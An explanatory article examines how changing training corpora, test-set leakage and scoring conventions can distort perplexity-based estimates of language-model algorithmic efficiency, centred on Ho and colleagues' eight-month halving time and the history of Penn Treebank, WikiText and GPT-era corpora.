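# How changing training text and test sets distort perplexity-based estimates of language model efficiency

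## What does a perplexity-based efficiency estimate measure?

A language model is a program that predicts text one small unit at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next unit. Language models have improved greatly since the early 2010s, partly because developers use far more computation to train them and partly because they have found methods that get more out of the same computation. An efficiency estimate is meant to measure how much of the improvement came from better methods. The researcher compares how well models from different years predict the same text, adjusts for the computation used to train each one, and credits the rest of the improvement to better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this with more than 200 models and concluded that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight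 months between 2012 and 2023.

The models being compared also learned from different text. If the text used in later years was better suited to the test, some of the apparent improvement in methods is due to the text.

The measure has recently moved from academic studies into policy debates. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common yardstick for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. He published scores for OpenAI's models on a fixed set of company code. Cotra and Denain (2026) used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the score had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

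### Loss and perplexity

A model predicts tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the designer's choice. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The text it learns from is called the training corpus. During testing, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model predicts text that the researchers held back from training.

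Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose (the numbers here are invented) that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 0.10, that after "I really" it gives "like" 0.25, and that after "I really like" it gives "chocolate" 0.02. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 1.39 and 3.91, and their average is 2.53. That average is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. Perplexity is its exponential, here about 12.6. For a text of K predicted tokens:

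loss = −(1/K) × Σ ln P(token | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. A perplexity of 12.6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 12.6 equally likely tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to every word in a 10,000-word vocabulary would have a perplexity of 10,000, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Some writers, including Pachocki, report the loss as "log-perplexity".

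Efficiency estimates use the loss, and the same percentage cut in perplexity lowers the loss by a different percentage depending on the model's starting perplexity. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues pointed out in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* that a 20% cut lowers the loss by 4.8% from a starting perplexity of 100, but by only 3.6% from 500.

### Penn Treebank and WikiText

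Most of the historical scores come from three test sets. The oldest, Penn Treebank, began as a resource for the study of grammar. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania labelled by part of speech between 1989 and 1992. Language modellers use only about a million of those words, taken from the Wall Street Journal of 1989, according to the documentation of the software library PyTorch-NLP. The usual version has no capital letters or punctuation, and it replaces every number with the letter N and every word outside the 10,000 most frequent with a single marker for "unknown".

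Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) introduced WikiText in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* to replace Penn Treebank, whose text they thought too far from real language. They used 28,595 articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", and kept the capitals, punctuation and numbers. WikiText comes in two sizes, each named for the number of tokens, in millions, in its training set. The larger is over 110 times the size of Penn Treebank, according to *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset*, a page by Salesforce, the company behind WikiText.

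| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Wall Street Journal | Wikipedia | Wikipedia |
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Validation tokens (for tuning) | 73,761 | 217,646 | 217,646 |
| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Tokens replaced by the "unknown" marker | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 use the same 60 articles as their test set, but their perplexity scores are not directly comparable because their vocabularies differ. A rare surname that is in WikiText-103's vocabulary may be replaced by the "unknown" marker in WikiText-2, and the marker is much easier to predict.

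### The same score with half the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with roughly two to predict the token (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

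Ho and colleagues count one method as twice as efficient as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. If a method from 2016 needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a perplexity of 30 and a method from 2018 needs 5 × 10^19, efficiency at that score has doubled in two years. The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed score to fall by half. With a halving time of eight months, the compute needed falls to an eighth after two years.

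Researchers can also express this gain as growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the estimated gain from better methods since a reference year. Epoch AI, the research group to which most of Ho's team belonged, describes it as the extra scale a developer would have needed to match a result without those methods. The measure covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes gains from later fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason step by step.

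Few pairs of models have exactly equal scores and known compute, so researchers fit a curve to many models and use it to estimate the compute savings. In the curve that Ho and colleagues fitted, the loss falls roughly with the twentieth root of compute, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%. Anything else that lowers the loss by 3.4% therefore looks like a doubling of efficiency, which means that a modest disturbance in the test score causes a large change in the efficiency estimate.

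### Why researchers keep using old tests

Researchers still use these tests, which nobody would design for today's models, because no other scores span the whole period. The best models of 2012 were recurrent networks (which process a text one token after another), and according to Epoch AI they struggled to produce a coherent sentence. They would all score zero on a modern programming or mathematics test. Perplexity gives every model a number on a continuous scale, and researchers have reported it on the same few texts for over a decade. Ho and colleagues could therefore collect most of their scores from about 200 published papers and had to run only 25 models themselves.

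Mikolov and colleagues noted that researchers used Penn Treebank with the same training text, test text and vocabulary, which was quite rare in their field. In this setup, they reported a perplexity of 141.2 for a good example of an older kind of model that predicts each word from counts of five-word sequences. In 2016, Merity and colleagues reached 70.9 with a neural network. Both models learned from the same 930,000 tokens, so a change of training text cannot explain the improvement. Once developers began using their own corpora, perplexity comparisons could no longer rule out that explanation.

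After long use, the test text is also publicly available. WikiText's 60 test articles came from Wikipedia, where anyone can copy them, and PyTorch-NLP downloads the Penn Treebank test file from a public code repository.

### What can pass for a better method

A confounder is something that changes along with a supposed cause and also affects the outcome, so people credit its effect to that cause. A farmer who tries a new seed in an unusually wet year may credit the seed for a good harvest that the rain caused. Here the supposed cause is better methods, the outcome is perplexity, and the confounder is the training text, which changed over the same years as the methods.

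Mikolov and colleagues had already warned that perplexity depends on the training and test data as well as on the quality of the model. In one of their experiments, the same five-word counting model had a perplexity of 415 on Wall Street Journal text after training on 223,000 words and 212 after training on 37 million. The kind of text is a bigger problem than the amount, because the formula has no term for the kind of text. Papers usually report the amount, and the estimate can allow for it through D.

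Two hypothetical models, A from 2018 and B from 2021, have the same architecture, number of parameters and number of training tokens, and therefore the same compute. Model A was trained on newspapers, and model B on a mixture with a great deal of encyclopedic writing. On WikiText-103, A has a loss of 3.20 (perplexity 24.5) and B has a loss of 3.09 (perplexity 22.0), which is 3.4% lower. A researcher who knows only the dates, sizes and scores will conclude that methods became twice as efficient in three years, although only the training text changed. On Penn Treebank, which is newspaper text, A would probably have the lower loss, and the same researcher would conclude that methods had got worse.

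Model B owes its lead to distribution match, the degree to which training text resembles test text in source, topic and style without being the same text. For example, one sentence in Penn Treebank contains the words "in composite trading on the new york stock exchange yesterday". A model trained on a lot of financial news will predict nearly every word of that phrase easily, while a model trained on novels will not. Formatting also matters. WikiText puts the comma inside a large number between two at-signs, a convention that a model learns quickly from the benchmark's own training portion (in-domain training) but would hardly ever encounter on ordinary web pages. Since many early models had in-domain training, match can improve the scores of old models as well as new ones, and Ho and colleagues call the direction of the effect "somewhat ambiguous".

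Leakage occurs when the training corpus contains the test text itself, or near copies of it. A model can then recall some of the test text instead of predicting it. Suppose that model A's training corpus had included a tenth of the test text, and that memorising those passages had cut A's loss on them from 3.20 to 0.50. Its average loss would fall to 2.93, which on the same flat curve would look like a nearly sixfold gain in efficiency. Leakage differs from distribution match in how the model does on new text of the same kind. On a Wikipedia article written last week, B would keep its advantage, but A would get no benefit from the test passages it had memorised.

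Changes to the scoring rules can also shift scores, even when the training text stays the same. The choice of token is the clearest example. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.05. If the word is one token, its loss is 3.0 and its perplexity is 20. If the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits the word into two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the probability of the whole word is still 0.05, but the average loss per token is 1.5 and the perplexity is 4.5. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. Scores also depend on whether the tester first undoes the benchmark's odd formatting, whether the model may keep learning during the test, and how far the tester moves the window of text forward between predictions. If the window moves far each time, the model has little preceding text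 to use at the start of each window, so its perplexity rises.

Ho and colleagues estimate that undoing WikiText-103's formatting, or changing the window step within realistic limits, changes perplexity by about 10%. This is about the same as their estimate of one year's progress in methods, but they argue that testing practice cannot plausibly have drifted by that much every year. Their argument is reasonable for gradual drift but weaker for a single jump. They also cite a recurrent network whose perplexity fell by around 30% when its designers switched from whole words to parts of words without changing the architecture. At 10% a year, that switch would look like more than three years of progress in any comparison between a model from before it and one from after it.

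Whether better training text counts as an efficiency gain is harder to decide. If a developer removes spam and garbled pages from a corpus and the resulting model predicts all kinds of text better, someone who wants to know what a given budget buys has good reason to call that progress. Ho and colleagues write that their figure covers improvements in both data quality and algorithms, and that their model cannot separate the two. Making the training text more similar to the test set is different, because it helps on text like the test but may not help elsewhere. A single benchmark score cannot distinguish a cleaner corpus from a more similar one, because both lower the loss at the same compute.

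## How was the eight-month halving time calculated?

The most direct way to measure a halving time is to pick one score and record how much compute successive language models needed to reach it. Ho and colleagues tried this in the first version of their paper, from March 2024, and the answer depended on the score. The halving time was 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, a large language model, and 5.9 months at the level of OpenAI's GPT-2. Estimates for image recognition had already varied in the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, calculated 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% and 0.67 months for 88%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used an estimated capability score in place of perplexity and still found yearly gains between 0.1 and 1.6 units at a given compute budget.

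Each of these comparisons uses only a few models, so Ho and colleagues fitted a single formula to all their models at once, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done. They then calculated the halving time from the formula's coefficients.

### The 231 models

The dataset contains about 410 language models from 226 papers, each with a reported perplexity on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. The formula requires each model's test perplexity, publication date, number of parameters N and training corpus size D. About 231 models had all four. Of these, 103 were transformers, the network design introduced in 2017 that most current language models use, and most of the others were recurrent networks.

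Ho and colleagues left out models that look up stored passages while predicting and models that learn from another model's outputs, because they expected such models to respond differently to size and data. They also used at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more, so that a paper with a dozen near-identical models would not dominate the fit.

D is the amount of distinct text in the corpus, so a network trained for a hundred passes over Penn Treebank's training text has the same D as one trained for a single pass.

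### How the date enters the formula

The starting point is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for transformers:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little training text. The larger the exponent α or β, the faster its term shrinks as the model or the amount of training text grows.

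Ho and colleagues then assume that better methods make every parameter and every token count for more, at a constant percentage rate per year. They define "effective" parameters and "effective" data:

N_eff = N × e^(r_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(r_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and r_N and r_D are the growth rates. If r_D is 0.9, a model from two years after the reference year with a corpus of one billion tokens counts as if it had six billion. Putting the effective quantities into the loss formula gives

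L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α × r_N × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β × r_D × t)

The year coefficients, α × r_N and β × r_D, are the only part of the formula that represents methods. The formula has no variable for architecture, training procedure or source of text, so it predicts the same loss on a given benchmark for any two models with the same publication date, N and D, even if one was trained on novels and the other on Wikipedia.

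The preferred version of the formula drops E, which the data were too sparse to estimate well. It also has separate constants A and B for each of the three benchmarks, because some texts are harder to predict than others. The benchmarks share the same exponents and year coefficients. The separate constants can account for a fixed advantage on one benchmark, for instance if the models of every year had been trained on more encyclopedic prose than newspaper prose. But an advantage that grows over the years still affects the year coefficients.

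### Choosing among 90 versions

Ho and colleagues compared 15 structures for the formula. Some allowed progress only in parameters or only in data, some gave each benchmark its own rate of progress, and others let the exponents differ between transformers and older networks or change over time. They fitted each structure with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients, for a total of 90 versions.

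The researchers ranked versions of the formula using leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the dataset, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. The version they chose had an average squared error of 0.0486, which means a typical error of about 0.22 nats, or 25% in perplexity. By their estimate, that is more than two years' progress. The version with the lowest error, 0.0485, had a separate rate of progress for each benchmark, but they chose the simpler one because it gives a single rate.

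Comparison versions without year terms did clearly worse, at 0.063 or above, so the publication date helps to predict the loss. Cross-validation doesn't show why it helps, because the year terms would also improve the predictions if later models had better-matched training text but no better methods.

In the version that Ho and colleagues published later in 2024 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, using a separate rate for each benchmark lowered the error from about 0.048 to 0.042, a larger improvement than in the earlier version. We would expect the rates to differ if training text had become more like Wikipedia at a faster pace than it had become like the Wall Street Journal. They could also differ because researchers tested different kinds of models on each benchmark.

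### From coefficients to months

The March version gives these estimates for the preferred formula. Dividing a year coefficient by its exponent gives the growth rate of the effective quantity.

| | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| Year coefficient | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Growth rate per year | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Doubling time | 11.8 years | 9.2 months |

Compute is roughly 6ND, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute, 0.96 per year, and

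halving time = ln 2 / (r_N + r_D) = 0.693 / 0.96 = 0.72 years

This is 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The figures differ slightly because theirs is the median of 100 estimates, not a calculation from one set of rounded coefficients. For each estimate, they drew a new dataset at random from the original one, with some models appearing twice and others not at all, and refitted the formula.

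An interval made this way measures how much the estimate depends on which models happened to be in the dataset, but it doesn't account for confounders. If training text became more similar to the test text over the years, nearly every resampled dataset would contain the same trend, which would shift the whole interval without widening it.

Almost all the estimated progress is in the data column. Taken at face value, this means that models came to need less text to reach a given loss, while the number of parameters they needed hardly changed. Better-suited training text would also show up in this column, because a token of well-matched text lowers the test loss more than a token of unrelated text. But the split between data and parameters is too uncertain to count as evidence of drift. Neither year coefficient differs from zero at the 5% significance level, and across the redrawn datasets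 one rises when the other falls. Only their combined effect is reasonably well determined.

### The 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014, the date of their earliest model with known compute, to 2023. They concluded that better pretraining methods had improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. They estimated that physical compute had grown about a million-fold, so effective compute had grown about 22 billion-fold.

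The first of these figures is very sensitive to the halving time. It corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months, which fits 14.4 times into nine years, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. A halving time of 8.4 months would give a gain of about 7,400-fold, and 6.1 months, the preferred formula's estimate in the NeurIPS version, would give about 210,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and point out that no pair of models in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used experiments and published estimates for individual innovations to account for a gain of 6,930-fold.

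### Why the published interval widened

The abstract of the March version gives an interval of about 5 to 14 months, and Epoch AI repeats it in its summary for general readers. In the NeurIPS version, the abstract by Ho and colleagues still says eight months but gives an interval of about 2 to 22. Most of the change comes from quoting a different estimate. The older interval belongs to the preferred formula alone, and the newer one belongs to a combination of many structures. The NeurIPS version also gives both estimates at the 95% level, which allows a comparison on equal terms:

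| Halving time in months (95% interval) | March 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Combination of structures | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the remaining differences. They rechecked their dataset and corrected errors, which they say moved the results by much less than the existing uncertainty. They also changed how they combined structures. In March they pooled the ten best pairs of structure and penalty, which could count one structure several times and leave others out. For NeurIPS they counted each structure once, with its best penalty, so the result better reflects how much the structures disagree.

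The new headline interval, more precisely 1.7 to 22.5 months, is a 90% interval, although the paper's main text labels it 95% at one point. The old interval used a different level, which makes the new one look slightly narrower by comparison. Over nine years, a halving time of 22.5 months would mean a 28-fold gain instead of a 22,000-fold one. A halving time of 1.7 months would mean a gain of more than 10^19-fold, and Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of such fast rates.

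### What the year term absorbs

A simpler formula shows how a change in training text gets into the result. Suppose that the loss of a language model really follows

ln L = a − s ln C − gY − hq

C is training compute and Y is the year. The slope s is the percentage by which the loss falls when compute rises by 1%, and g is the yearly fall in the loss that better methods bring about. The last term is the confounder: q measures how well the training text matches the test text, and h is the effect of one unit of match on the loss. Suppose also that match improves by c units per year at given compute, apart from random variation:

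q = q0 + cY + random variation

A researcher who has no measurements of q has to leave it out. Substituting the second equation into the first shows what the fit will find:

ln L = (a − h × q0) − s ln C − (g + hc)Y + random variation

The researcher wants g, and the fit returns g + hc. To turn this into a compute saving, the researcher asks how fast compute could fall each year with the loss unchanged:

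inferred growth of effective compute = (g + hc)/s

The true figure is g/s, so the error is hc/s. Adding more models would not reduce this error, because models from later years would also have training text that better matches the test set.

Leakage, a cleaner corpus, more preceding text during the test, or a more favourable scoring rule would have the same effect in the algebra as a closer match between training and test text, provided it lowered the loss and became more common over time.

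The fit can also understate progress in methods. When models trained on general web text replaced models with in-domain training, the training text probably matched the benchmark less closely, which would make c negative for that period.

The change need not be gradual either, because the formula fits a single jump as a steady trend. If models are spread evenly over eleven years, compute is unrelated to date, and the loss drops once by 5% halfway through, a straight-line fit will show a fall of about 0.7% every year. Larger jumps are possible. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the corpus cut perplexity on WikiText by about a third.

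### Why small errors grow

The slope s is small, and the error in effective compute is hc *divided* by s. If two models have the same compute and their losses are L1 and L2, the second appears more efficient by a factor of

(L1/L2)^(1/s)

The exponent s is 0.05 on the twentieth-root curve that Ho and colleagues describe. A spurious 0.5% annual fall in the loss would therefore look like about 10% more effective compute each year, since (1/0.995)^20 ≈ 1.1.

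Their published exponents imply an even flatter curve. When parameters and data grow together in the best proportion, the slope of the two-term formula is αβ/(α + β), which is 0.025, or about 1/40, for exponents of 0.068 and 0.040. Their remark that a year of progress lowers perplexity by around 10% fits this slope better than 1/20. With growth in effective compute of 0.96 per year, a slope of 1/40 lowers a perplexity of 60 by about 9% in a year, while a slope of 1/20 would lower it by 18%.

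| Spurious fall in loss | Apparent compute gain, slope 1/20 | Apparent compute gain, slope 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.10× | 1.22× |
| 1% | 1.22× | 1.49× |
| 5% | 2.8× | 7.8× |
| 10% | 8.2× | 68× |

Ho and colleagues got an extreme result when they tried a formula with total compute in place of separate terms for parameters and data. Its slope was only 0.004, so a 0.5% fall in the loss would look like a 3.5-fold gain in compute. The formula gave halving times of one to five months, which they rejected as implausible.

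The slope itself may be wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the year terms assume every developer has the same methods at any given date. In reality, some developers have better methods than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also use larger corpora, the fit attributes some of the methods' benefit to corpus size, so the estimated slope is too steep and the estimated progress too slow. If developers with better methods need less data and therefore use less, the errors are reversed.

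Whitfill simulated this with the dates and corpus sizes from Ho's dataset and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit returned 16.5% a year when the correlation between corpus size and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He also noted that controlled experiments put the data exponent at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, the higher exponent would mean that their estimate of the rate of progress was about nine times too high and that the true halving time is more than six years.

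He presents the ninefold figure as a first pass. The comparison is loose because the experimental exponent describes how fast the loss approaches an irreducible floor, while the preferred formula has no floor, which by itself tends to make the fitted exponent smaller. Even so, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and wrote there that most of the measured progress might come from better data.

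Whitfill assumes the hidden factor is unrelated to the date, while the drift in training text matters because it follows the date. The two problems can occur together. If match also rises by k units for each unit of ln C, because developers with bigger budgets assemble better-matched corpora, the inferred growth becomes (g + hc)/(s + hk). The hk term lowers the estimate and can offset some or all of the error from c.

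Without that complication, the slope does not affect the *share* of measured progress that is due to match, which is hc/(g + hc). In the March fit, the loss falls by about 2.4% a year when parameters and data are held fixed in the best proportion. If drift in match lowered the loss by 0.5% a year, it would make up about a fifth of the measured progress, and removing it would lengthen the halving time from 8.7 months to about 11. Changes in the text would have to lower the loss by about 2.4% every year for more than a decade to account for all of the measured progress.

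## What text were language models trained and tested on from 2012 onward?

In 2014, a typical language model learned from less than a million words of a single newspaper. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. Researchers kept using the same few test sets, so training text sometimes became more similar to the test text and sometimes less.

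### The benchmark's own text, 2012 to 2018

For most of the 2010s, benchmarks came with their own training text, and researchers trained only on that text. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), Graves trained his networks on the training portion of Penn Treebank. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals trained a medium-sized network for 39 passes over the same text and a large one for 55.

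With so little text and so many passes, a large network starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Zaremba and colleagues countered this with dropout, which randomly switches off some connections during training. Their best network without dropout was small and had a perplexity of 114.5, while their large network with dropout reached 78.4. Both used the same text, so the gain came from dropout and the larger network it made usable.

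These models captured little beyond the subject matter of their benchmark. When Zaremba and colleagues gave the large network the opening "the meaning of life is", it produced text about loan growth, thrifts and commercial paper. Those topics suited its test set, which came from the Wall Street Journal.

WikiText provided more text in 2016, but models were still trained and tested on text from the same benchmark. In *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (2018), Baevski and Auli trained a transformer on WikiText-103's own 103 million tokens and reached a perplexity of 18.7 on the benchmark. Their model is the earliest GPT-type transformer (one that predicts each token only from those before it) in the dataset of Ho and colleagues.

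Ho and colleagues write that most of the models in their dataset learned from a larger corpus, so they expect the change of training text to have a minor effect. This is hard to reconcile with their own count. Transformers make up less than half of the dataset, and most of the rest are recurrent networks, which researchers normally trained on the benchmark's own text. Some of the transformers were trained that way too. It seems likely that at least half of the models were trained on the benchmark's own text, in which case the switch to general corpora divides the dataset into two large groups.

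### GPT-2 and the removal of Wikipedia

OpenAI turned to more varied training text in 2019 with GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) observed that most earlier work had used a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction. To get variety while avoiding the web's many low-quality pages, they collected every page that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in a post with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. The 45 million links, none from after December 2017, yielded about 8 million documents and 40 GB of text, called WebText. OpenWebText, a public corpus built in the same way, has about 9 billion tokens according to Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. That is nearly 90 times the training portion of WikiText-103.

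Radford and colleagues then deleted every Wikipedia document. Many test sets draw on Wikipedia, and they worried that overlap between training and test text would complicate their analysis.

Radford and colleagues scored GPT-2 zero-shot, without training it on the benchmarks or their unusual conventions. The marker for unknown words, which is common in Penn Treebank, occurred only 26 times in WebText, GPT-2's training set. They therefore undid as much of the benchmarks' formatting as they could before scoring, which lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. They also divided the total loss by each benchmark's own word count to make the results comparable with those of older word-based models.

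| Test | Benchmark's own training text | Best earlier perplexity | GPT-2, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million tokens | 46.54 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-2 | 2.1 million tokens | 39.14 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million tokens | 18.3 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word | about 1 billion tokens | 21.8 | 42.16 |

GPT-2 did much better than earlier models on benchmarks with little training text. It did only slightly better on WikiText-103, and much worse on One Billion Word, a large collection of news sentences. Radford and colleagues attributed the poor result partly to the size of that benchmark and partly to its shuffled sentences, which remove the context that earlier sentences would provide. The pattern suggests that a general corpus can substitute for in-domain text only when in-domain text is scarce.

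In the WikiText-103 row, GPT-2 had nearly 90 times as much training text as its rivals but lowered the loss by only 1.6%, so the fitted formula will make it look inefficient for its date. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-2 is one of a few models whose WikiText scores would have been better if their training text had included Wikipedia.

### Wikipedia returns

In 2019, a team at the chipmaker Nvidia trained a GPT-2-type model with 8.3 billion parameters. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) describes the training corpus as 174 GB of text from Wikipedia, news sites, stories and OpenWebText. To prevent leakage, the team removed the articles in WikiText-103's test set. They kept the rest of Wikipedia, so the training text still resembled the test text. The model's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 10.81, against a previous best of 15.79.

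Shoeybi and colleagues call this a zero-shot result, as Radford and colleagues did theirs, but Megatron-LM's training was in some ways closer to in-domain training than to GPT-2's. GPT-2's training text contained no Wikipedia documents, whereas Megatron-LM's contained nearly all of English Wikipedia, presumably including most of the articles in WikiText-103's training portion, though without the benchmark's formatting.

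OpenAI put Wikipedia back in 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, assembled GPT-3's corpus from these sources:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 16% | 0.43 and 1.9 |
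| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

When training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues sampled more often from the sources they thought better. Wikipedia supplied 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of those the model processed. That 3% was about 10 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times the length of WikiText-103's training portion. The rest of the corpus may also have moved closer to the test text, because Brown and colleagues kept only Common Crawl pages that resembled a set of high-quality reference texts. That filter cut 45 TB of text to 570 GB.

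The open research group EleutherAI followed the same recipe in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), a corpus that anyone could download. It combines 22 sources into 825 GiB of text, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code and film subtitles. English Wikipedia makes up only 6.38 GiB, but the group repeated it three times in each pass over the whole corpus, more than any other source. Gao and colleagues call Wikipedia "a standard source of high-quality text for language modeling". Two years earlier, Radford and colleagues had left it out because so many test sets used it. The problem is that developers want to train on the same high-quality text that is used for testing.

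### Filtered web crawls

Since then, open corpora have grown to trillions of tokens, mostly by taking more text from web crawls and filtering it better. Patel and Han use UltraFineWeb as their example of a 2025 corpus. It has about a trillion tokens of English, which its developers selected from FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. Filters of this kind use a classifier, a small model that predicts which pages will improve a language model trained on them. Neither corpus has a separate Wikipedia component, but both include some Wikipedia pages from the crawl.

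Other developers still add Wikipedia on purpose. OLMo 2, the open model whose design Patel and Han used to represent 2025, was trained on a mixture of about 3.9 trillion tokens. About 3.7 billion of these, or 0.1%, came from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, whereas Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's training. The amount is still close to the 3 billion Wikipedia tokens that Brown and colleagues started with for GPT-3, because an encyclopedia grows far more slowly than a web crawl.

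The match between training text and WikiText could have improved or worsened as Wikipedia's share of training text fell. Even one pass over all of Wikipedia trains a model on the source of the test text. And a classifier that favours clear explanatory prose will tend to keep pages that resemble Wikipedia, wherever they come from.

### How the old tests dropped out of use

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on all of Wikipedia, so they left out the four Wikipedia-based tests reported for GPT-2, whose text was "entirely contained in our training data". These were the two WikiText sets and two tests that measure prediction of single characters or bytes. They also left out One Billion Word, because a large fraction of it was in the corpus. Penn Treebank was the only traditional test left, and GPT-3 scored 20.50 on it, against GPT-2's 35.76.

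They kept Penn Treebank, arguing that it predates the modern internet. That argument is reasonable for the 1989 newspaper articles, which were not published on web pages, but weaker for the benchmark, because its test file is online.

The large laboratories stopped reporting scores on Penn Treebank and WikiText at different times, over roughly three years from 2020 to 2023. DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, has a WikiText-103 score that Ho and colleagues use as a reference level. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no score on Penn Treebank or WikiText, and it withheld the model's size and the makeup of its training corpus. Ho and colleagues could cite only rumours about GPT-4's design and a press report on how many times it had gone through its data. The scores disappeared at about the same time as the other figures that an efficiency estimate needs. OpenAI published loss figures again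 in 2026, but measured them on its own private code.

Overlap was one reason for the decline. Another was probably that customers and researchers could learn little from perplexity on old articles about a model that could write programs and pass exams. Patel and Han trained small models on corpora from different years. They decided against measuring loss on a fixed text because the corpora differed, and used ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions instead.

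WikiText is still used in smaller-scale research. It is a standard test in work on model compression, where engineers store a model's parameters with fewer bits, or remove some of them, and check how much perplexity rises. The test's age does little harm there because both versions of the model were trained on the same text, so any advantage from that text is largely common to both. Its age becomes a problem when someone compares the uncompressed model's score from such a paper with the score of a different model from another year.

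Researchers also still train on WikiText for experiments that need little compute. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) reports a test of how transformers encode word order, using Transformer-XL, a design from 2019. The model was trained on WikiText-103's training portion with two graphics processors, for what works out to about 17 passes through the text. An analyst who added the model to a dataset like Ho's would have to date it 2025, although its architecture and training text are both from the 2010s.

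### Which models are missing

Nearly half of the models Ho and colleagues collected lacked a figure needed for the formula. The remaining models are not a random sample of any year's models, and the reasons models are missing have changed over time.

Information missing from papers on early models was usually left out through careless reporting. Many papers didn't state the number of parameters, but Ho and colleagues could often work it out from the description of the network or take it from an earlier model that the paper had copied. They note that data from before 2017 are still sparse. Developers of recent frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, keep such details secret, so careful reading can't recover them. Gao and colleagues encountered an early case when they measured GPT-3's perplexity through OpenAI's paid service. Gao and colleagues had to assume that the four models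 on offer matched four sizes in the GPT-3 paper, because OpenAI had not said how large they were.

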